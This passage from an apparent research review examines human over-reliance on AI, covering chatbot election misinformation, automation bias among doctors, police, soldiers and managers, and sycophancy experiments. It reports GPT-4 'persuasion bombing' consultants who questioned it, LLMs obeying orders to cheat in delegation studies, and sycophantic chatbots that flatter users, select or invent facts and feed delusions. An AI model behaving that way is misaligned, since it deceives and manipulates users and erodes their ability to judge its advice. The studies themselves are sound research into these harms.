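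*Pew finds 8% of U.S. adults use AI chatbots for election information* (2026) reports that 71% of these users checked claims they had come across elsewhere, and 40% wanted suggestions on how to choose whom to vote for. About 3% of all adults therefore sought help deciding how to vote. In Verasight's April survey, *Views on AI in elections* (2026), 63% of adults said they would not be comfortable using a chatbot for this.

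For The Washington Post, Schaul and Duncan asked six popular chatbots for voter guides to addresses in every US county, analysed more than 3,000 of the guides, and found that they were often wrong. ChatGPT listed a Senate race in Missouri that did not exist. Claude described local politicians in Wyoming as candidates for federal office. Many of the errors came from websites that were apparently written with the help of AI.

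*ChatGPT Is Giving Voters Ludicrous Misinformation Right as the Midterms Hit* (Wilkins, 2026) counts as errors the 48% of cases in which chatbots failed to say which congressional district an address was in, but leaving out the district is less harmful than naming the wrong one. When the chatbots did name a district, they were wrong 22% of the time, so overall they gave the right district for about 41% of addresses and the wrong one for about 11%.

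Another study, by the Dewey Square Group for a non-profit organisation, put real voters' questions to seven chatbots and AI search tools. In October, 13.9% of the answers about how to vote were inaccurate or out of date, and 5.9% could have misled someone, for example into missing a deadline, according to Bot Mutiny's *AI Chatbots Gave Wrong Voting Info and Candidate Lists Before Midterms* (2026). Accuracy depended more on the chatbot than on the question. On voting questions, Claude gave wrong or outdated information one time in three, Microsoft's Copilot one time in four and ChatGPT one time in ten. OpenAI and Anthropic disputed parts of the findings.

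These figures allow a rough estimate of the damage. The United States has about 270 million adults. If 8% of them used chatbots for election information, 40% of those asked about registration, polling places or postal voting, and 5.9% of the answers could mislead, then

270 million × 0.08 × 0.40 × 0.059 ≈ 510,000

people would have received a misleading answer if each asked one question. Far fewer would have lost their vote, since many were already registered or would have seen the correct date elsewhere. But that could still be enough to matter in a close race, especially if the errors were concentrated in one state.

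An earlier study, States United's *AI and Elections*, was more encouraging. It tested ChatGPT and Google's AI search results, and found factual errors in 8.2% of ChatGPT's answers and 6.9% of Google's in autumn 2025, but none in 402 responses in early 2026. However, the questions covered only three states, and many of Google's responses were by then just lists of links, which left little room for false statements. ChatGPT's lists of candidates for governor were incomplete 88.9% of the time. A voter is unlikely to notice a missing candidate, so this is the electoral version of an omission error.

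In NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026), chatbots debunked false stories about three-quarters of the time. One expert told NPR that a teacher would be "ecstatic" if students did as well with a traditional search engine.

Whether voters should use chatbots depends on what they would do otherwise. For a registration deadline, they could check the state's election website, which is run by election officials and takes about as long to consult. ChatGPT mentioned such a site in only 39.4% of its responses to States United. In a crowded local race, voters might otherwise pick a familiar name, and a chatbot that is sometimes wrong may well be better than a guess. Yamil Velez, the political scientist who led the eight-week experiment on covert persuasion, told The New York Times that few voters will spend hours researching their options for a county office.

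Velez also warned that chatbots probably favour candidates who appear more often in the local press and on social media, because their views are easier to find. Campaign strategists have noticed, and some have started publishing more material in formats that chatbots handle well, such as bullet points.

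## Professional operators: doctors, police, soldiers and managers

Organisations that use AI for serious decisions usually promise that a trained person will check its output. Professionals know their subject and have to answer for their mistakes, so they should catch more errors than the students and survey participants described so far. They catch many, but the number depends a good deal on how their employer arranges the check.

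### Why the check fails

Professionals often see the machine's recommendation before forming their own view, so it can act as an anchor. They are also usually short of time. *Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026) tested both problems on 28 pathology experts. The experts estimated the percentage of tumour cells in 20 tissue images, first alone and then, two weeks later, with an estimate from non-generative software that detects cells. They had only ten seconds for half of the images.

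When the experts made their final estimates of the percentage of tumour cells, they gave a weight of 0.55 to their own earlier estimates and 0.44 to the AI's. With a time limit, the weights were 0.50 and 0.48. The AI made their estimates more accurate on average. But one kind of DNA test requires at least 25% tumour cells, and in 38 cases an expert whose earlier estimate was on the correct side of that threshold followed the AI to the wrong side. In 29 cases the AI corrected an expert's mistake. Time pressure didn't make the harmful changes more common, but it raised the average error in those cases from 19 to 28 percentage points. Some of the 38 estimates might have crossed the threshold anyway, because people rarely give identical estimates two weeks apart.

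Disagreeing with a machine can also take more work than agreeing with it. Software may let a user accept a recommendation with one click but require a written reason to reject it.

Then there is blame. In 2025 Michael Bernstein and colleagues asked 1,334 people to imagine they were jurors in a case against a radiologist who had missed an abnormality. When it was a brain bleed and no AI was involved, about 56% sided with the patient. This rose to 73% if an AI had spotted the bleed, and was 50% if the AI had missed it too, though the difference between 50% and 56% could be chance. A radiologist who thought only about lawsuits would therefore have a reason to agree with the AI. If p is the chance that the AI is wrong, overriding it would reduce her legal risk only when

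50p > 73(1 − p),

which means when p is above 59%. This is a rough calculation, since it treats all mistakes as missed bleeds, but it shows how someone could sensibly protect herself by following advice that she thinks is probably wrong.

### Doctors who receive wrong advice

In the most direct tests, researchers deliberately give doctors wrong advice. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a 2025 randomised trial with 44 doctors in Pakistan. All had completed 20 hours of training on LLMs, including how to evaluate their output. Each doctor diagnosed six written cases and could consult recommendations from GPT-4o. For half the doctors, the researchers had put errors into three of the six recommendations. These doctors scored 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9% for the others. After statistical adjustment,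 the difference was 14.0 percentage points.

Only half of the cases contained errors, so the gap on those cases was probably about 28 points. About 70% of the participants consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician. If the whole gap came from them, it was about 40 points for that group. But the comparison group had correct advice on every case, and the trial had no group without AI, so some of the gap reflects how much the correct advice helped.

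Doctors may also agree with a wrong suggestion because they would have made the same mistake without it. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro, 2026) measured this by running an LLM-based assistant in every consultation but hiding it from the doctor in some. Thirteen family doctors held 260 consultations with simulated patients. When the assistant was wrong, doctors gave the same wrong diagnosis 55.8% of the time if they saw its suggestion and 38.8% of the time if they did not. So about two-thirds of the apparent over-reliance would have happened anyway, and the remaining 17 points could be due to chance. The assistant also raised the share of consultations in which the doctor listed a correct diagnosis from 62% to 75%. One of the researchers works for the company that makes the assistant.

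Experience only partly protects professionals from misplaced trust in AI. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms using suggestions they believed came from an AI. The researchers had written the suggestions themselves and made the first ten correct, which may have built trust. When a suggestion was wrong, the accuracy of inexperienced radiologists fell from 80% to 20%, and that of very experienced ones fell from 82% to 46%.

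Showing doctors why an AI reached its conclusion doesn't reliably protect them from its errors. In a randomised study of 457 clinicians, described in *From model failure to system harm*, systematically biased AI reduced diagnostic accuracy by 11.3 percentage points, and explanations based on the image did not significantly help. That AI was not generative, but LLMs that cite sources have a similar problem. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) had 46 physicians answer questions about skin disease, then showed them an LLM's answer with its sources and let them revise their own. Accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. But when physicians had been right and the LLM was wrong, they gave up the right answer in 15 of the 23 cases where they thought a source supported the LLM, compared with 2 of the 25 where no source seemed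 to.

The physicians' opinions of the sources were not randomly assigned. Physicians who already found the LLM's answer convincing may have judged its sources more favorably, so the sources may not have caused all of the difference.

### What the percentages are percentages of

Yan, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic AI Enhances Physician Trust in Clinical Decision Making*, studied physicians using an "agentic" system, an LLM that can use tools such as web search. The physicians over-relied on the system in 49 of the 205 cases where it was wrong (23.9%) and rejected it in 5 of the roughly 110 cases where it was right (4.6%).

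"Over-relied" is also a strong word for what happened. Three physicians ranked three AI models' answers to 315 cases, mostly from exams and textbooks, and the researchers counted a wrong answer as over-reliance if a physician ranked it first. The physicians had to rank one answer first even if all three were wrong, and ranking at random would have put the agentic system first a third of the time. They ranked its correct answers first about 95% of the time, so they were fairly good at telling correct answers from wrong ones.

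Much lower rates of harm can also be misleading. *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) found that adopting the AI's mistakes made pathologists' conclusions worse in only 0.2% of AI-assisted readings, but this is partly because the AI was rarely wrong. The table compares harm as a share of all AI-assisted readings with harm as a share of those in which the AI was wrong.

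| Study | Type of AI | Wrong answers accepted | Share of all cases | Share of cases where the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yan and colleagues | Generative | 49 | 15.6% of 315 | 23.9% of 205 |
| Chanda and colleagues | Generative | 17 | 2.3% of 736 | 35.4% of 48 |
| *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* | Not generative | 12 | 0.2% of 5,264 | 10.0% of 120 |

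The 48 cases in the second row are only those in which the physician's first answer was right. The share of all cases is the better measure of how much harm a tool does, but the last column better shows how well people check it. Rosbach and colleagues' often-quoted "automation bias rate" of 7% is a share of all cases (38 of 560), including those in which the AI was right and could not have misled anyone.

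### Routine checking

Many people now check AI output as a repetitive task, for example by confirming labels in data that will train other models. *Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025) studied this with 2,784 paid online workers. Each worker saw ten tables from company reports and had to say whether a greenhouse gas emissions figure, supposedly extracted by AI, was correct. The researchers had supplied the figures themselves, copying errors that LLMs typically make.

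The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites this experiment as evidence that people correct AI less often when correcting takes effort. Workers who had to enter the right figure whenever they rejected a suggestion did reject fewer, and they missed more errors. But they also rejected fewer correct suggestions, and their overall accuracy was slightly higher, at 68% compared with 66%. Requiring the extra work would still be a bad choice where missing an error does much more harm than rejecting a correct suggestion.

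The kind of error mattered far more. Workers caught 82% of misspelt or invented numbers and about 77% of figures taken from the wrong year or category. When spotting an error required understanding the rules for what counts as an emission, they caught only 31%.

A bonus for the most accurate tenth of workers made no difference. Workers who were sceptical of AI missed fewer errors than those who liked it, though they also rejected more correct suggestions. But fewer than half of the workers answered the questions about their attitudes to AI, and sceptics may differ from enthusiasts in other ways.

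### Police and face recognition

Face-recognition software compares a photograph with a database and lists the people who look most similar. It is not generative, but police have trusted its output much as people trust a chatbot's confident answer. In June 2026 the American Civil Liberties Union counted 15 people known to have been wrongfully arrested in the United States after a false match (*Florida Man Sues Police Over Wrongful Arrest*, 2026). Nobody knows how many searches police made or how many mistakes never became public, so this count can't give an error rate, but the cases do show how the checks on matches failed.

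One of the 15 is Robert Dillon, whom police arrested in August 2024 on suspicion of trying to lure a child at a restaurant in Jacksonville Beach, Florida. He lived more than 300 miles away. Law Commentary's *Florida Man Sues Police Over Wrongful Arrest Linked to Facial Recognition Search* reports that an officer's notes recorded a "93% match". That number measures how similar two images are, not how likely Dillon was to be the man. Suppose police search ten million photographs and one innocent person in a million would score that highly. The search would return about ten innocent people and at most one culprit, so before police consider any other evidence, each person has at most about a one in 11 chance of being guilty.

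Police did have a second check, because a restaurant employee picked Dillon's photograph out of a line-up, as Biometric Update's *Wrongful arrest based on false FRT match sparks lawsuit from Florida man* reports. But the software had selected Dillon because he looked like the man in the video, so a witness who remembered that man was likely to choose him too. Better evidence was available from licence-plate records. A search of them found no trace of his car near the restaurant, according to the ACLU, which represents him in a lawsuit against the police.

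Angela Lipps, a grandmother in Tennessee, spent more than five months in jail over bank fraud in Fargo, North Dakota, where she said she had never been. Her bank records showed that she was in Tennessee, according to a fundraising page that her lawyer verified (A&E). Fargo's police chief apologised in March 2026, after learning that the facial recognition match had come from a neighbouring department's software and not from a state database (MPR News' *Fargo police chief apologizes for mistakes in AI-aided arrest* (2026)). Police will struggle to judge how far to trust a lead if they don't know where it came from. In September, Lipps sued the city and a detective for $10 million, according to TechSpot's *Grandmother jailed for six months after facial recognition mistake*.

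Written rules did not prevent these arrests. Police policies in both Jacksonville Beach and Florence, Kentucky, described face matches as investigative leads. Florence police arrested Alain Vizcay Osorio for cheque fraud in 2024, and prosecutors dropped the charges after he showed that he had not been at the bank. In November 2026 a federal judge let his lawsuit against the detective go ahead, ruling that the constitution forbids arrests based only on "an uncorroborated conclusion by AI" (ID Tech's *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed* (2026)). The detective denies wrongdoing, and the court has not yet decided the case. The judge also thought that the detective would probably not have got the warrant if he had fully explained how he identified Osorio. A judge who signs a warrant is supposed to be an independent check, but has to rely on what the police say.

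### Soldiers and targeting software

Soldiers may have seconds to decide, and the enemy has an incentive to mislead them. In 2003, American Patriot missile batteries in Iraq shot down a British jet and an American one, killing three airmen. A Pentagon advisory board later found that the system was largely automatic and that its operators had been trained to trust the software. Neither the Patriot system nor the targeting software described below was generative.

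Experiments on this are rare. In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024), Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to identify aircraft in a simulated military task. Participants gave an answer, received advice that supposedly came from an AI or a human analyst, and could then change their answer. People who knew least about AI were slightly inclined to distrust it. People who knew a little were the most likely to over-rely on it, and this levelled off among those who knew the most. A short introduction to AI might make a recruit trust it more without making her better at judging its advice. But the participants were members of the public rather than soldiers, and the researchers did not randomly assign how much they knew about AI.

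In April 2024 the magazine *+972* and the Hebrew website Local Call published an investigation by Yuval Abraham into Lavender, a targeting program that the Israeli military used in Gaza. Six Israeli intelligence officers told him that early in the war Lavender had marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants, and that the army approved its use after a check of a sample found it about 90% accurate. One officer said he spent about 20 seconds on each target, mainly to confirm that the target was a man.

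At 90% accuracy, the software would have marked about 3,700 of the 37,000 people by mistake. Checking for a male voice or name would find few of these errors, since most of those people would also be men. The Israeli military denied that it used AI to identify militants. It called the software a database for cross-referencing intelligence and said that analysts had to examine each target independently. The officers were anonymous, and outsiders cannot fully check either account.

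### Managers who argue with an LLM

The tools described so far only make recommendations, but a chatbot can also defend its own. Researchers observed this when 72 employees of Boston Consulting Group used GPT-4 to decide which of a fictional company's clothing brands deserved investment (Walsh, in *How generative AI 'persuasion bombs' users*). When the consultants questioned an answer, GPT-4 tended to argue harder for it instead of correcting it, a pattern the researchers call "persuasion bombing".

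GPT-4 first added more statistics and analysis to support its conclusion. If the consultant persisted, it apologised, praised the consultant and promised to be transparent, but kept the same conclusion. After further questions, it used a wider mixture of arguments, claims to credibility and friendly language. An apology can make the model seem to have reconsidered when only its tone has changed.

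The study covered 4,339 prompts, but Walsh gives no figure for how often consultants gave in. Some of the "escalation" may also have been ordinary, since someone who asks a chatbot to justify its answer should expect more supporting evidence. GPT-4 is also an old model. Still, the finding points to a weakness in asking a chatbot to check itself, because the reply comes from the same system that made the mistake, just as the video call in the Arup fraud came from the people who had sent the suspicious email. The researchers recommend checking facts outside the chat and using a separate LLM to criticise the first one's answers, but the study tested neither.

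### Delegation and dishonesty

Managers can also use machines to do things they would be ashamed to do themselves. Nils Köbis and colleagues tested this in *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (2025), which covers 13 studies with more than 8,000 participants. In the basic task, people reported a die roll and earned more for higher numbers, so they could profit by lying.

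About 95% of participants were honest when they reported die rolls themselves. When they had to give a machine explicit rules for what to report, about 75% were honest. But when they could set a general goal, somewhere between maximising accuracy and maximising profit, only 12% to 16% asked for full honesty. Setting the goal to profit makes the machine lie without the person having to lie or order a lie. A sales manager who tells software to maximise revenue could be in a similar position, although most real frauds, unlike lying about a die roll, harm particular people.

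These first machines were simple programs, not generative AI. In later studies, participants wrote instructions in ordinary language for LLMs or for other people. They did not consistently ask the LLMs to cheat more than they asked people to, but the LLMs were much more likely than people to obey when told to cheat fully. A company that gives a job to a machine may therefore lose the safeguard of an employee who refuses dishonest orders. Explicitly forbidding the particular kind of cheating reduced this obedience more than general appeals to ethics did, but usually did not eliminate it.

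### Deciding first

One possible remedy for anchoring is to make professionals commit to an answer before they see the machine's. This is a form of cognitive forcing, which adds a step that interrupts quick judgement and makes people think. In 2021 Zana Buçinca and colleagues tested three versions on 199 people choosing healthier ingredients for meals. Participants had to decide first, wait for the machine's advice or ask for it. Taken together, the three designs reduced over-reliance more than explanations did, but did not eliminate it. Participants tended to dislike the designs that helped them most.

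Chanda and colleagues' physicians also answered first. They rejected 64.6% of the LLM's wrong advice and 35.7% of its right advice when it disagreed with them. By the formulas used earlier for Shaw and Nave's puzzle-solvers, that gives

d′ = 0.37 − (−0.37) = 0.74

c = −½ × (0.37 − 0.37) = 0.

The physicians were only a little better than the puzzle-solvers (d′ = 0.62) at telling good advice from bad, but they did not lean towards accepting advice. This may be partly because they had already given an answer. The comparison is loose, though, because the physicians' figures exclude every case in which they and the LLM agreed.

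A randomised trial gave less encouraging results for having doctors make their own diagnosis before seeing the AI's. In *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (2026), Everett, Bunning and colleagues gave 70 doctors a version of GPT-4 designed to compare its reasoning with theirs. Doctors scored 75% with ordinary resources, 82% when they made their own diagnosis first, and 85% when they saw the AI's first. The difference between the two orders could be chance, but doctors who saw the AI's diagnosis first scored 8.9 points higher on the final diagnosis and next steps.

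The AI was usually right in this trial, scoring 87% by itself, so anchoring on it did little harm. The trial can't show which order is safer when the AI is wrong. When doctors decided first, they typed their diagnoses into the chat and the AI anchored on them. Its list included all three of a doctor's initial diagnoses in 48% of sampled cases, compared with 3% when the AI went first. A hospital that wants two independent opinions would have to stop the doctor and the AI from seeing each other's diagnoses before giving their own.

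Another approach is to tell doctors when to be careful. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial with 72 doctors in which three of six recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1 again contained deliberate errors. Half of the doctors also saw ChatGPT's general accuracy and a traffic-light rating for each recommendation, based on the average judgement of three other LLMs. They scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the rest (95% interval 1.4 to 13.9). The warnings may work less well in practice, because other LLMs can probably spot an error inserted by a researcher more easily than one they would have made themselves.

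### Accountability and the law

Holding people responsible for their performance helped the students in Skitka and colleagues' experiments, but it did less for professionals. In 1998 Kathleen Mosier and colleagues tested 25 airline pilots in a flight simulator and told some of them that they would have to explain their performance. This made no difference, perhaps because pilots always expect to explain themselves. Pilots who said they felt more accountable made fewer errors, but they may have been more careful to begin with.

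What people are accountable for also matters. The mock jurors' verdicts would reward a radiologist for agreeing with the machine, whereas the Kentucky ruling holds a detective accountable for accepting a match without checking it.

The EU's AI Act makes the companies that build AI partly responsible for human oversight. Article 14 requires them to design "high-risk" systems, which include many used in medicine, policing and recruitment, so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand a system's limits, override its output and stop it. They must also be able to remain aware of automation bias, the tendency towards "automatically relying or over-relying" on the system.

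Awareness alone is a weak remedy. Wrong advice lowered the scores of the doctors in Pakistan despite their training. The power to override is also limited, because people can use it only after they notice that something is wrong.

Article 14 is stricter about systems that identify people remotely by their faces or other physical features. At least two competent people must separately verify a match before anyone acts on it. EU or national law can waive this requirement for police and border authorities where it would be disproportionate. Even when the rule applies, two officers who compare the same photographs may both be fooled by the same resemblance, so Lipps's bank records would have been a better check than a second look at her face.

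These duties were due to apply from August 2026. A package of amendments called the Digital Omnibus delayed them to 2 December 2027 for systems in listed areas such as policing and recruitment, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. They will not apply to targeting software, because the Act exempts systems used exclusively for military purposes.

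## Flattery: how AI strengthens what its user already believes

The doctors who typed their own diagnoses into the chat before seeing the AI's often had them repeated back, and could easily have mistaken this for a second opinion. The same thing can happen in any conversation with a chatbot. For example, someone who suspects that a colleague is undermining her might ask why he would leave her out of a meeting. If the chatbot suggests reasons that fit her suspicion, she may become surer of it and take it for granted in her next question.

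This loop combines the user's confirmation bias with the model's sycophancy, a tendency to agree with or flatter its user. Confirmation bias leads people to look for evidence that fits what they already believe and to read ambiguous evidence as support for it. Search engines already reinforce this bias, because people who expect caffeine to be harmful tend to search for its risks rather than its effects. But a search engine can only return existing pages, while an LLM can write new support for whatever the user believes.

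### Why models agree

In one common method of post-training, people compare pairs of an LLM's replies. A second model learns to predict which reply people prefer, and the developer trains the LLM to write replies that this model scores highly. If people prefer agreement even slightly, the LLM can learn to agree. Sharma and colleagues found in 2023 that both people and the models that predict their preferences sometimes chose sycophantic answers over truthful ones. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o within days because it flattered users excessively. The company said the update had given extra weight to users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

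*A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (Batista and Griffiths, 2026) suggests that a model may also agree with a user because it treats the user's guess as a request for supporting examples, or simply because it continues the conversation in the way that best fits what the user has said.

Their experiment shows how this can mislead people without any praise. They adapted a puzzle that the psychologist Peter Wason introduced in 1960. Participants saw the numbers 2-4-6 and had to work out the rule behind them. Most people first guess something like "numbers that increase by two", and they tend to test it with examples that fit. Here the rule was only that all three numbers were even, so examples like 8-10-12 could not reveal the mistake. In each of three rounds, the 557 participants stated a guess, rated their confidence in it from 0 to 100, and got another example from a chatbot.

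| Examples from the chatbot | Found the rule | Change in confidence (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Chosen to fit the participant's guess | 8.4% | +9.5 |
| Chosen by GPT-5.1 without special instructions | 5.9% | +5.4 |
| Chosen to contradict the participant's guess | 14.1% | −20.6 |
| Random even numbers | 29.5% | −56.8 |

The ordinary chatbot had much the same effect as one told to confirm people's guesses. A fifth group used a chatbot that was told to make people feel intelligent but could choose its own examples, and 11.8% of them found the rule. The harm therefore seems to come more from the choice of evidence than from the compliments. Most people who saw random numbers did not find the rule either, but they learned that their first guess was wrong. However, 16% of the random-number group left before giving a final rating, compared with 2% of those whose guesses the chatbot confirmed, so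 the gap in confidence is less certain than it looks in the table.

### When the loop settles and when it runs away

Whether a user's confidence settles or keeps growing depends on how she counts the chatbot's agreement. Suppose she is 60% sure that her colleague is undermining her, which is odds of 1.5 to 1, and thinks the chatbot is twice as likely to agree if she is right as if she is wrong. By Bayes' rule, each agreement that she counts as fresh evidence multiplies her odds by 2, so after n agreements they are

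1.5 × 2ⁿ.

Suppose she counts each agreement half as much as the one before, because her questions are becoming more leading and the chatbot has no new information about her colleague. Each agreement then multiplies her odds by less: 2, 2^½, 2^¼ and so on. The exponents 1 + ½ + ¼ + … add up to 2, so her odds can never exceed 1.5 × 2² = 6, a probability of about 86%.

| Agreements so far | Confidence if each counts as fresh evidence | Confidence if each counts half as much as the last |
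|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60% | 60% |
| 1 | 75% | 75% |
| 2 | 86% | 81% |
| 5 | 98% | 85% |
| 10 | 99.9% | 86% |

If the chatbot would have agreed whatever the truth was, even 86% is too high. The right multiplier is then 1, and she should stay at 60%. Treating every agreement as equally weak evidence would only delay the error. With a constant multiplier of 1.1, she would still pass 99%, but after 44 agreements instead of seven.

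*Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2026) describes a simulation of a fuller version of this loop. The simulated user has no confirmation bias and always applies Bayes' rule. In each round she states an opinion, and the chatbot looks at two facts, each with a 60% chance of pointing towards the truth. An impartial chatbot passes on one of them at random. A sycophantic one reports, or invents, whatever best supports the opinion she just stated. The researchers ran 10,000 conversations of 100 rounds for each level of sycophancy and counted how often the user became at least 99% sure of something false.

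This almost never happened with an impartial chatbot, but it happened half the time with one that was always sycophantic. Forbidding the chatbot to invent facts reduced the problem but did not remove it, because the chatbot could still choose which truths to mention. Telling the user that the chatbot might be sycophantic also helped a good deal. She went wrong more often than with an impartial chatbot only when 10% to 50% of its replies were sycophantic. Above that, she noticed the flattery and stopped learning from it. Selective truths misled a user who knew of the risk more often than inventions did, probably because they are harder to detect.

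A simulation can show that a mechanism is possible, but not how often it operates in real conversations. Chandra and colleagues wanted to explain cases like Eugene Torres's. Torres, an accountant with no history of mental illness, came to believe within weeks of talking to a chatbot that he was trapped in a false universe. On its advice, he took more ketamine and cut ties with his family. He eventually suspected that it was flattering him, but the delusion continued. The Human Line Project has documented almost 300 such cases, but they can't show how many of these people would have become ill anyway, or what share of users they represent.

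### Quarrels and political opinions

Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, tested how often 11 models endorsed what users had done or planned to do. They report that models did so "49% more often" than people, which understates the difference. The figure appears to be an average of percentage-point gaps across three sets of prompts, and The Decoder also reads the gaps as percentage points. On general requests for advice, people endorsed the user's action 39% of the time and models about 87%, more than twice as often.

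These rates exclude replies that did not clearly take a side, and the typical model took a side on only 885 of the 3,027 requests. The researchers also used 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a quarrel and ask whether they were in the wrong. They picked posts where the forum had judged the poster to be in the wrong, and the models sided with the poster in 51% of them. The comparison figure for people is 0% only because the researchers selected the posts by the forum's verdict, and individual readers may well have disagreed with that verdict.

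Cheng and colleagues then had 800 people discuss a quarrel from their own lives with a chatbot that either endorsed or disapproved of their actions. Those whose actions it endorsed rated themselves about 1.0 point more "in the right" on a seven-point scale, and were about 0.5 points less willing to apologise or otherwise make amends. Among 1,605 people who imagined themselves in someone else's quarrel and read a single reply, the effects were larger, at about 1.5 to 2.0 points and 1.0 to 1.5 points respectively. When participants wrote to the other person, 75% apologised or admitted fault after disapproval and 50% after endorsement. Whether participants thought the advice came from an AI or a human made no clear difference.

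People also rated the endorsing chatbot as 6% to 9% more trustworthy and were 13% more willing to use it again. Some called it "objective" or "fair". A company that trains its models to please users or bring them back therefore has little reason to reduce sycophancy.

None of the participants talked to a neutral chatbot, so the experiments can't show how much of the gap came from flattery and how much from criticism. The researchers had found that people often took neutral replies as mild endorsement.

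In three experiments reported in *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence* (Rathje, Ye and colleagues, 2025), 3,285 Americans had short conversations with chatbots about gun control, abortion, immigration or healthcare. As a neutral comparison, a control group in the first experiment talked about cats and dogs instead, according to *Sycophantic chatbots inflate people’s perceptions that they are “better than average”* (Hedrih, 2026). Chatbots instructed to validate people's views made those views more extreme and people more certain of them, and raised people's opinion of their own intelligence and empathy. Chatbots that challenged people had the opposite effect on their views, but people enjoyed them less and thought them highly biased.

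In the third experiment, which separated validation from facts, one-sided facts accounted for most of the change in opinions, while validation accounted for most of the enjoyment. This fits the number puzzle and suggests that removing compliments from a chatbot would do little to stop it entrenching people's views. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (Conlon and Schwardmann, 2026), a later review of the results, reports that chatbots without special instructions had no effect on political attitudes.

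### A small bias that grows

A feedback loop can also involve many people, because AI learns from human judgements and people then learn from AI. Glickman and Sharot (2024), in *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, followed a bias through each stage of such a loop. They showed 50 people sets of 12 faces, each set for half a second, and asked whether the faces were, on average, more sad or more happy. Exactly half of the sets were more sad. They then trained an image-recognition program on the 5,000 answers. People in a new group gave their own answer and then saw the program's.

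| Stage | Sets judged "more sad" |
|---|---|
| First group of people | 53.1% |
| AI trained on their answers | 65.3% |
| New group, before seeing the AI's answers | 49.9% |
| New group, first block of trials with the AI | 50.7% |
| New group, last block of trials with the AI | 61.4% |

The last two rows are based on answers people gave before they saw the AI's answer for that set, so people had absorbed the AI's bias and were not just copying its answers. When the researchers replaced the AI with people who had studied the first group's answers, the bias did not grow.

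The program exaggerated the bias because it was trained to predict unreliable answers. If someone guessed every time and said "sad" 53% of the time, the best prediction would always be "sad". Glickman and Sharot confirmed this by training the program on random answers that leaned three percentage points toward "sad", after which it classified every set as sad. When they added the same lean to accurate answers, the program's bias stayed at three points. Post-training might similarly turn raters' slight preference for agreement into a strong tendency to agree, but this experiment did not test that.

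After 300 trials, the new group was still less biased than the AI, and people who learn only from the AI have no obvious reason to become more biased than it is. For the bias to keep growing, someone would have to train another AI on their answers, which the experiment did not do. The AI was also not generative, though the researchers report that people picked up biases from a popular image generator too. People who worked with an accurate AI became more accurate.

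### Support on request

All of this can happen to someone who wants to know the truth. It becomes misuse when an official, investigator or campaigner has already reached a conclusion and uses a chatbot to obtain what looks like independent support. Readers of the resulting report usually see the chatbot's answer but not the question, so they can't tell that the question was leading and discount the answer.

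Asking repeatedly has a similar effect. Suppose a chatbot would wrongly support a conclusion 30% of the time. Someone who asks five times and keeps the best answer has a

1 − 0.7⁵ ≈ 83%

chance of getting support at least once, if the answers are independent of one another. A reader who sees only that answer will take it for much better evidence than it is.

In the clearest documented case, officials of the US Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), which the Trump administration had set up to cut spending, reviewed grants from the National Endowment for the Humanities in 2025. They gave ChatGPT short descriptions of the projects and asked whether each one related "at all" to diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI), according to the court ruling quoted by Techdirt (2026). An official then put ChatGPT's reasons into the spreadsheets that DOGE used to choose which grants to end. One of the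 cancelled grants was $349,000 to replace a museum's heating and air-conditioning system (Rogelberg, 2026).

In May 2026 a federal judge ruled that the mass termination unconstitutionally discriminated against particular viewpoints and that DOGE had no legal authority to carry it out (SDNY Blog's *The Devil Made Me Do It Defense Rejected*). The scholarly organisations that sued say ChatGPT's list replaced one drawn up by the endowment's staff (ACLS), but according to the ruling, the two lists were combined. This could have happened without ChatGPT flattering anyone. The question's words "at all" set such a low bar that a truthful answer could often be yes, and ChatGPT's reasons made a policy decision look like an assessment of each project.

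In Britain, West Midlands Police recommended barring supporters of the Israeli football club Maccabi Tel Aviv from a match in Birmingham in November 2025. The chief inspector of constabulary later concluded that confirmation bias had influenced the recommendation (Jacques, 2026). The home secretary told Parliament that the force had consulted Dutch police about a match that led to violence, but not police in Greece, Ukraine or Denmark, where the club had played more recently and more peacefully (Parallel Parliament, 2026). The force's evidence also mentioned a match against West Ham that never took place. The chief constable eventually said the error came from Microsoft's Copilot (Computing, *West Midlands police admit AI error*).

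The force said its mistakes were unintentional. The inspector's findings concern the officers' bias and don't show that Copilot invented the match to please anyone. An officer looking for reasons to worry about the club's supporters may just have been less likely to check a convenient one. Neither this case nor the American one shows an official becoming more certain over a series of flattering replies, as participants did in the experiments.

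Anyone who receives such evidence can easily test it by asking the same model the opposite question. If the model supports both conclusions equally readily, its support is no reason to believe either.

### When agreeable advice still helps

Sycophantic models can still correct people, just as chatbots can talk people out of conspiracy theories. Conlon and Schwardmann provide the strongest evidence that this happens in ordinary use. They gave 1,500 people ten decisions each from a set of 30, such as how to invest money, how much to give a stranger and what a stock market would do. Participants first said which way they were leaning, then some talked to a chatbot before deciding and others did not.

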